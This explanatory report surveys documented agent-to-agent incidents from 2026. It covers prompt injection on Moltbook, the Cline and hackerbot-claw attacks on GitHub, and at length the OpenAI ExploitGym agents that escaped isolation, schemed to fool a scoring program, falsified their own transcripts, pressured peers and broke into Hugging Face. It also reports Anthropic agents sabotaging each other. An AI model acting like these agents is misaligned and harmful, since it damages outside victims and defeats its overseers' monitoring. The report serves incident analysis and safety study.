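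An agent can also weaken its own position without any obvious fault. In Project Deal, the agent looking for the bicycle said in its public post that it had "up to $100" to spend, which a careful buyer would probably have kept quiet. Reid and colleagues warn that developers train language models to serve one user at a time, so the models may not reliably keep one party's information from another. If such a leak raises the price, the seller will record only a good sale, and the buyer's company could find the leak in its own transcript only if it had a reason to look there.

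False statements are similarly hard to catch. Another agent in Project Deal said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human. The remark did no harm in a conversation about spending a day with someone's dog. But if a seller's agent invented a rival offer, the transcript would look like normal haggling, and the buyer might pay more because the buyer's agent couldn't easily check the claim.

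Reid and colleagues describe simulations in which agents misrepresent their position to get a better deal. They also point out that a stronger agent is better able to find and exploit a flaw in a weaker one. The company that gains from this has little reason to investigate, and the company that loses may not know there is anything to report. If the losing company finds out later, it can't reverse the deal on its own.

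A company that negotiates often could look for such losses by randomly assigning different models to similar deals and comparing the average prices. It would need a lot of deals. Anthropic used 161 items that had each sold at least twice to measure differences of about $2.50. The result would be an average, like the margins at German petrol stations, and would not identify which deals had gone badly.

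## Agents that pass instructions to each other on open platforms

In a negotiation, the worst that one agent can usually do to another is talk it into a bad deal. On a platform where strangers can post, an agent's text may also lead another agent to do something unrelated to the conversation, such as reveal a password or run a program. In early 2026 this became a practical concern on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Security researchers documented the incidents there unusually well, but most of them involved only one AI agent or none.

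### Why an agent may follow what it reads

The bots that priced *The Making of a Fly* read only each other's prices, so neither could make the other do anything except change a price. A language-model agent receives its operator's instructions and the email, web page or message it is working on as one sequence of words. Developers mark which words came from the operator and train the model to give them priority, but training only makes this likely.

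Prompt injection, the technique behind EchoLeak, exploits this weakness. An agent can use it to give another agent instructions by planting text that the other agent follows.

Answering requests is often part of an agent's job, so it can't ignore every request it reads. If a hotel's booking agent asks for a guest's passport number, the traveller's agent has to judge whether the hotel needs it, which a filter that searches for suspicious words can't do.

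Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that agents on Moltbook ignored the site's general guidance, such as staying on topic, until it became an explicit step in the checklist they work through.

### Moltbook and its exposed database

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own machines. Li (2026) explains in *The Moltbook Illusion* that an OpenClaw agent wakes every four hours or more, reads the site, decides whether to post, and goes dormant again.

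Moltbook's size depends on what one counts. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage that advertised more than 2.8 million agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the 40 days to 9 March, but only a little over 120,000 agent profiles. Registration counts were easy to inflate because a simple script could create any number of accounts. At the end of January, the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each.

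That last figure comes from *Hacking Moltbook*, which describes how the cloud-security company Wiz got into the site's database on 31 January. Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote all the code. Wiz's researchers found within minutes that anyone could read and change the whole database, because the site had not switched on a basic access control. The database held login tokens for every agent, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. An outsider could have taken over any account, or added instructions to posts that thousands of agents would read.

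Wiz edited one post to confirm this and alerted Moltbook, which closed the last gap just over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. A researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

The exposed database does not qualify as an agent-to-agent incident, because the fault did not depend on any interaction between agents. A site without agents would have leaked data in the same way if it had the same setting. Wiz doesn't report that anyone misused the data, so the leak counts as a demonstrated vulnerability. It did have one real but minor consequence: Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand.

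Some of the private conversations are closer to an agent-to-agent incident. They contained keys to OpenAI accounts, and anyone holding a key could run up charges on the account. Wiz describes the keys as shared between agents but also writes that users shared them, so it is unclear whether the agents acted on their own. If they did, and nobody used the keys, this was a near miss. The owners' OpenAI bills would show whether anyone used them.

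### Counting hostile posts

Estimates of how much Moltbook content was hostile range from under 3 per cent to over 18 per cent, mostly because researchers counted different things. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory finding that 2.6 per cent of content contained prompt injection. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of posts and comments for text patterns typical of seven kinds of attack. They found 15,915 matches, which they put at about 4 per cent of all content, but classed only 3.7 per cent of those matches as prompt injection, or about one in every 800 posts and comments. Simula's share is about twenty times higher, so the two teams probably defined prompt injection very differently.

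*When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 18.28 per cent of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a much broader category. Two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, produced 7,179 posts in two campaigns, including 1,018 in a single minute. Their total is equal to about a sixth of the number of posts the study flagged, so a large number of hostile posts can come from a few agents.

A study by Manik, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), found that 18.4 per cent of posts contained language urging some action. The two figures are nearly the same but measure different things, because a post can urge a harmless action, such as trying a useful tool.

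Zhang and colleagues also report that hostile posts scored six times as high as others, and conclude that the platform rewarded attacks. The scores are poor evidence for this. The top post had 730,718 points, though the dataset contained only 27,269 agents. Four posts account for more than half of the points that hostile posts received. Another popular post described a flaw in the voting system, so someone may well have faked the votes.

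Among responses to hostile posts, 7.5 per cent warned about or reported the post, 4.9 per cent were compliant, and 17 per cent discussed it as philosophy. An agent that wrote a compliant reply may not have done anything else.

### How much people drove the activity

An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any time. Li therefore measured how much the gaps between each account's posts varied, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. An account that scored below 0.5 looked autonomous, and one above 1 looked as though a person had intervened. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

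Timing is an imperfect guide to whether an agent acted autonomously, since a person can tell an agent what to post on its regular schedule. Li also classified fewer than a fifth of the accounts in the data. Other evidence also suggests heavy human involvement. Wiz found that people could post directly while posing as agents, and Li found that four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments, with their timing coordinated to within a second. None of the six widely shared episodes that Li traced, which included agents founding a religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

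Whether a person or an agent wrote a hostile post matters for the first condition of the test, that at least two autonomous systems took part. If a person wrote the post and one agent obeyed it, only one autonomous system took part.

These studies document attempted attacks on Moltbook, but they can't establish whether any agent harmed its owner because of another agent's post. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used data from passive monitoring of the site, but an owner's loss would appear in a bank statement or the agent's transcript. To establish harm, researchers would have to match a post to an agent that read it, and then to what that agent did next. One post contained a hidden request to reply with a particular word, apparently to find out which agents would obey. A reply with that word would show that an agent had followed a stranger's instruction, but not that its owner had lost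 anything.

### The unauthorised Cline release

The GitHub cases have clearer consequences. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about 5 million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to sort the problem reports users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent had broad permission to run commands.

In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan describes finding that an attacker could take control of the agent through the text of a report, then reach the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions. At this stage, Khan had demonstrated the vulnerability on a copy of the project, where the agent complied in every test.

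Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline, without success. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day.

Someone had probably already used the flaw by then. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched GH Archive, a public copy of GitHub activity, and recovered a deleted report that an account called glthub-actions had filed on 28 January. The report used text copied from Khan's tests, which had been publicly visible.

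Cline told Khan on 11 February that it had revoked all its publishing credentials, but it had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw.

That version stayed available for about eight hours. Khan and StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for software projects, each detected it, and StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded about 4,000 times. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) added that the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. The harm was slight but realised, because users still got a program they had not asked for.

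Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. Bargury thinks it was a bug bounty hunter, because the same account had tested a New Relic project the day before and the added software was harmless.

Of the three agents in Bargury's title, only the one that sorted problem reports acted in the attack. Cline was the product under attack, and the intruder installed OpenClaw. An automated release job also played a part, but it only executed the commands it received, like the database in the Replit case. The release therefore fails the first condition, since it seems to have involved one AI agent and a person who misled it.

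### An AI reviewer that refused

Ten days later, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking projects belonging to Microsoft, the monitoring company Datadog and others. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), StepSecurity's account of the campaign, lists seven targets but gives conflicting counts of how many ran the bot's code: four, five and six. At awesome-go, a popular directory of software, the bot stole a token that would have let it change the project.

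Most of these attacks exploited ordinary mistakes in GitHub workflows, the scripts that run automatically when someone proposes a change. The token theft was actual harm, but the workflows contained no AI agent, so these attacks don't count as agent-to-agent incidents.

The attack on a project called ambient-code differed because the project used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review proposed changes. The attacker replaced the project's instructions for the reviewer with instructions to make an unauthorised change and post a false approval. Claude identified these as an attack, refused to follow them and advised against accepting the proposed change. The attacker then tried a subtler version, which Claude also refused, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

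Sharma calls this detection the only defence that held, but Sharma's own account describes another, since the workflow did not let the reviewer edit files. The reviewer could still post comments, so its refusal probably mattered most in preventing the false approval, which might have persuaded a maintainer to accept the change.

*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes two similar refusals at the company. The bot filed two problem reports aimed at a Claude tool that assigns such reports to teams, and the tool identified both as attacks. In another Datadog project, the bot did run a command and add a harmless change. Datadog's AI review system had raised an alert 33 seconds after the first attempt there began. GitHub's audit logs and Datadog's settings showed that the bot could not have altered the main code, and the engineers found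 that no critical secrets were at risk.

The refusals at ambient-code and Datadog are the best candidates here for agent-to-agent incidents. They happened in live projects, and any harm would have come from one agent acting on another's text. They were near misses if hackerbot-claw was an agent. The evidence that it was is mainly its description of itself and how it worked, and a person could have written some or all of the messages.

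Relying on such refusals would be unwise, since the agent at Cline complied every time. Hamsen and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which put an attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at 21.7 per cent. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the chance is 58.4 per cent in ten attempts.

### The takeover of Trivy

The worst losses were at Trivy, a widely used program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. On 1 March 2026 someone with a stolen access token deleted years of Trivy releases, renamed the project and put an empty one in its place. In *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, Robert describes finding the empty project after an installation failed at home. Automated checks that downloaded Trivy from GitHub stopped working.

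Sharma says hackerbot-claw stole the token early on 28 February. But Robert reproduces a timeline that Trivy's maintainers built from GitHub's audit logs. It shows someone using the token more than 15 hours earlier. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* traces the theft to a throwaway account called MegaGame10418, which attacked Trivy shortly after midnight on 27 February, about five hours before the automated campaign began. The maintainers think the same attacker controlled both accounts, but it is unclear whether an AI agent ran the throwaway one.

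Robert concludes that an autonomous bot carried out the attack, but the timeline makes this doubtful. Even if it was a bot, the workflow that leaked the token was an ordinary script. The takeover was actual harm caused by a security fault, and there is no sign that two AI agents interacted.

The attacker also published two tampered versions of Trivy's extension for a code editor. These versions tried to start as many as five AI coding agents on a developer's machine, with instructions to look for passwords and other secrets. The versions were available for about 34 hours, and Robert found no published figure for how many people installed them. The instructions came from an ordinary program, so this would not be an agent-to-agent incident even if the agents had obeyed. The attack shows how an attacker can use agents that a victim already has.

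As at Cline, the first clean-up missed a credential. Aqua Security reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the attacker kept access after 1 March. On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and altered 76 of the 77 version labels on a related tool. Projects that used them ran code that stole their secrets. Aqua warned that attackers were using stolen credentials to spread malware further. This was much more serious than the February damage, and it required no AI agent.

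### Why security disclosure leaves better records

These incidents left far better records than the commercial negotiations between agents, partly because much of the activity took place in public on a platform that neither side controlled. A company whose agent accepts a bad price keeps the transcript to itself. GitHub had removed hackerbot-claw's account, but Hamsen and colleagues could still retrieve its activity log. StepSecurity used GitHub's public event data to help reconstruct the March attack on Trivy after someone deleted the discussion of it. At ambient-code, GitHub preserved the AI reviewer's written reasoning in a public job summary, so outsiders could read why it refused.

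Software makers also have a strong reason to publish incident details. Cline and Aqua had to tell users which versions to remove, and such a warning is useless without version numbers and times. After a bad bargain, a company usually has nobody outside it to warn.

People who find flaws also gain from publishing them. Khan got credit in the official advisory, and StepSecurity and BoostSecurity used their reports to promote their products. They therefore have some incentive to exaggerate, and Sharma presents the campaign as the start of an era in which AI agents attack each other. But rivals and victims can check the same public data. BoostSecurity's timeline casts doubt on Sharma's account of the Trivy theft, and Khan's warnings about Cline's credentials proved correct.

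Disclosures still tend to record flaws more than losses. Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in only five of the 285 Agent Incident Registry records that came from responsible disclosures or research demonstrations. Even the best of these reports are one-sided. GitHub's logs record what hackerbot-claw did, but only the attacker's transcript could show how far a person was directing it.

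## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. This is the best-documented case so far of AI agents causing harm by working together. OpenAI had the attacking agents' transcripts and let outside researchers read about 1,300 of them, whereas investigators of hackerbot-claw had only the traces it left on GitHub.

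OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### How isolated agents found each other

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use it to retrieve a secret code called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own closed environment.

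Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with each other were among those 198.

The agents got around their isolation by misusing internal software they all shared, and some later altered parts of their own records. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a message asking for ideas about its impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a message board. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

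Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. They had read a paper on ExploitGym and expected a scoring program to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent the next few days trying to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

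### From the message board to Hugging Face

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier tests that would show how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted private data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent repeated the method and shared it, and hundreds of others switched to the attack. That afternoon a third agent ran its own commands on the servers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board took part.

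According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They also took a 731 MB private file from a user's account. During the attack, they misused an application and an account belonging to customers of two other companies, the cloud provider Modal and one that OpenAI does not name.

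Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. The attack caused actual harm, although neither company's report gives a cost.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large group of agents stopped running at once. The main coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that morning, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

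OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn about the scoring program. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, but both motives seem to have been common.

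### Delegation and shared rules

About ten hours after the first message, a newer agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger computing budget. The older agent sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The newer agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some of those agents passed parts of the work on to others.

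In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 50 per cent, but even 15 per cent would be a lot of agents. Direct orders explain only part of the attack. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour as a reason.

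Most of the messages were less formal. Wijk and colleagues counted about 37,000 that shared information or ideas, about 19,000 that asked a question or made a request, and fewer than 4,000 that they classed as coordination.

The agents also developed rules for working together. These let an agent put a "hold" on something the others shared or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared, and only its owner was supposed to replace it. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to upload it. The teammate checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

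The rules did not always work. Another agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. When none of them replied, it went ahead.

Personal mailboxes are the clearest example of a practice spreading from one agent to another. The first agent to set one up, on 9 July, never received a message in it. About five hours later a second agent seems to have had the same idea independently, and its mailbox did receive messages. The investigators later found an agent that inspected another agent's mailbox and decided to copy the setup.

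On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed for this, and they sent 429 signed messages during the period investigated. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Occasionally, one agent limited the harm by objecting to another's plan. One agent was using a system that the agents had already broken into, and it had access to an email account. It asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

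### What the interaction added

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The most convincing example concerns the scoring program. An agent stops running after it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the program scores that answer. With the board, an agent could arrange for information to reach the others after it had finished. On 11 July, one agent that had received help from several others revealed part of how OpenAI ran the scoring program.

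Such experiments could ruin an agent's chance of passing, so an agent working alone would have had little reason to try them. Coordinators recruited agents that had little computing budget left, and sometimes pressured them. One reluctant agent received a message saying its sacrifice would save "hundreds". Another agent volunteered for a test and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

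The other results on the investigators' list include shared tools, better internet access and modified copies of the programs in the test. Wijk and colleagues caution that without more experiments it is hard to know how difficult these were to achieve, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goal. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scoring program.

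These results concern cheating on the test, and the investigators do not claim that breaking into Hugging Face required more than one agent. The first steps may not have needed a group. In May, an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a file, and in July the same agent both found the credentials and first extracted private data. But hundreds of other agents learned that method from the board within hours. Less than 13 hours after an agent first ran commands on one server, the group controlled parts of several clusters. A single agent would probably have done less damage, and more slowly.

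Nobody has rerun the attack with agents working alone to check this. OpenAI has locked away the research model that most of the agents used, and the investigators could not run it themselves.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a controlled comparison on a related task, finding security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens. Separate agents, which each searched an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

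The group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of the flaws it found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the areas that both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the group did find some that the separate agents missed.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that coordination probably helps more in a real attack, where agents can combine discoveries and act before defenders respond. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation and wrote without access to the METR investigation. The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument because its later steps used credentials and methods that other agents had posted.

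The interaction may also have made agents more willing to join. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and "peers doing it". The investigators found one agent that decided not to take part. They found between three and six that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none did.

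It is hard to tell how much the group changed each agent's behaviour. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been easier to persuade. Nearly all of them were also copies of the same model. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a project. If copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, 700 agents joining an attack is much weaker evidence of peer pressure than 700 people doing so would be.

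Training probably contributed too. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes the models extended this habit to unofficial channels. It had also trained the research model while an earlier message board was in use.

On balance, the attack qualifies as an agent-to-agent incident because it depended on agents passing each other credentials, methods and work, although a single agent might have been able to break into Hugging Face by itself.

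### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in shared software asking other agents to upload a file it needed. Others found such notes and began to add their own. By late May, some agents had also reached the internet, and an internal team saw an agent using the message board.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the shared software as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

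The agents generated so much traffic that the shared software failed on 4 July. This time, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff replaced the software, which erased the old messages, and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

OpenAI writes that its incident-response leaders did not realise in early July that the board existed or how significant it was. Yet its responders had seen the agents using an earlier board on 27 June, 11 days before the new one appeared. The company fixed the security flaw it had found but does not seem to have treated the communication between agents as a problem in itself.

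OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response. It also says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the claim already knowing what to look for.

The public learned of these warnings only after the attack. Some could have counted as separate incidents or near misses, such as agents using other people's Hugging Face credentials in May.

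### How two companies discovered they had the same incident

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. It said that "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the entire intrusion. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. It suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely available model without safeguards. Most of the agents used a model that OpenAI had never released.

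Hugging Face's evidence came from its own systems, which had logged more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours. It says such work would usually take days.

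The log recorded the attackers' actions but not their reasons or the messages between the agents. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Anyone compiling a list of incidents that day could have recorded an attack by an unknown criminal using AI, without knowing that hundreds of agents had organised it among themselves.

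OpenAI contacted Hugging Face soon after the disclosure, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July.

The two companies discovered by accident that their security incidents were connected. On 19 July a security alarm led OpenAI to investigate agents that were attacking its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage.

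On 21 July, OpenAI told the public about the attack, ten days after its agents first extracted private data from Hugging Face. By 28 July, Hugging Face had published a detailed technical timeline, as Willison noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

Each company had only part of the evidence, as did the manufacturer and the supplier that disagreed about a deadline. But OpenAI and Hugging Face could match their records because the same credentials, server name and storage account appeared in both.

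### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could interview researchers and request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

On the first two visits they worked with up to 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the activity.

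OpenAI then gave the investigators a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to the agent probably responsible. They could run this check because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

The fuller set also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent. All the examples were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

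OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators read, but OpenAI does not say whether they are. The message board is a useful check on the transcripts, since an agent that changed its own transcript would not automatically change its posts. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the board, but saw none succeed.

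Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to search them for particular kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and pick out passages for the investigators to read. These AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues found this help indispensable but unreliable. One AI reader missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart. Another described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it. The readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and the investigators could not be sure they would have noticed if a reader had lied. The counts of messages and agents are therefore more trustworthy than the judgements about motive.

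OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, including its dates, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates left out the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI responded. The account of the warnings, including the decision on 27 June, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

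OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some figures, such as the sizes of the agents' budgets. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in places they mark. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

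### A test with real victims

The agents were taking part in a test, not working for a customer. About 95 per cent used the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not plan to release. The rest used a publicly sold model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. This result is preliminary, and OpenAI has a reason to reassure its customers.

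The incident therefore can't show how often commercial agents do such things. The figures can't be turned into a rate even for the test itself, because Wijk and colleagues say only that OpenAI launched "at least tens of thousands" of agents. The share that joined the board would be about 6 per cent if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 1.5 per cent if it launched 80,000.

The test still counts as an incident because neither Hugging Face nor the customers whose accounts the agents misused had agreed to take part.

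Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 has coordinated without permission. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of the model used public code repositories to communicate between separate test runs. The model also pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

Anderson cites a case that occurred outside testing, in which a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage. Anthropic disclosed it in November 2025. One agent split the work into harmless-looking tasks and passed them to other agents, which helped the group get past Claude's safeguards. People had set up this system to carry out an attack, whereas the OpenAI agents organised themselves against their operator's wishes.

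### When the agents' tasks conflict

The agents in ExploitGym had different tasks but could all benefit from the same way of cheating. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents could not all succeed. It told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a piece of software on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model it tested.

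With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent later wrote that its peers "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, in which the agents typically explained the conflict, cleaned up and asked for a human to decide. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. In some of the Mythos 5 runs that ended in a truce, one agent had first locked the others out and then reversed it.

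The OpenAI agents had conflicts too. One agent found that another had changed something the first had put a hold on, and it reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that someone "reckless or malign" was responsible. But the agents had a common aim and a place to talk, and they mostly harmed outsiders, whereas the agents in Anthropic's experiment mainly damaged each other's work. The models and their training also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

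Anthropic knew that none of the three agents had started out hostile, because it had given them their instructions. If the agents had belonged to three separate operators, each with only its own agent's transcript, the operators could not have been sure of that.

The experiment ran only on machines that Anthropic had set up, so it was not an incident. But Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen "in real-world deployment" inspired the experiment. It does not say when the behaviour occurred, whose agents were involved or whether anyone lost work.

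## How incident databases count agent-to-agent events

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but an incident database would probably record it as one event. Kumar and colleagues explain that the Agent Incident Registry uses a single record for each campaign, however many victims it has. Any count of agent-to-agent incidents depends on choices like this, and even more on how the people or programs classifying the events assign causes.

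*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) provides the closest thing to a published count. It collects 62 documented failures of AI agents and attributes 7 mainly to interaction between agents or to something they shared, such as a memory store. Interaction contributed to another 10, bringing the total to 17, or 27 per cent.

Of the 62 failures, 35 came from the AI Incident Database, 26 from companies' postmortems and researchers' disclosures, and one from MIT's AI Risk Repository. The failures date from 2023 to July 2026. The study leaves out robots, self-driving cars and simulations. Because it includes exploits that researchers demonstrated on live products, neither the 7 nor the 17 is a count of actual harm.

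### The first safeguard that could have worked

CASE divides the control of AI agents into four ordered layers: controls on a single agent, management of interaction between agents, human oversight, and operations such as monitoring and rollback. Telukunta and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest layer that would have stopped it if that layer had worked properly, and recorded any other contributing layer as secondary.

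| Layer | Main layer | Secondary layer | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent controls | 52 | 1 | 53 |
| Interaction or shared state | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Human oversight | 2 | 41 | 43 |
| Operations | 1 | 48 | 49 |

The totals add up to more than 62 because most incidents involved several layers.

A hypothetical case from the paper illustrates the rule. A company has thousands of agents handling IT problems. One of them misclassifies a harmless login anomaly as a stolen password and writes its conclusion to a memory store that the others read. Other agents act on this entry by locking accounts and quarantining devices, and staff receive thousands of alerts that each look plausible.

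A better check on the first agent's uncertain judgement would have prevented the event, so the rule assigns it to single-agent controls and records interaction only as secondary. But if no other agents had read the memory store and acted on the error, the mistake would have been just one wrong note, so the same event at a real company would be an agent-to-agent incident.

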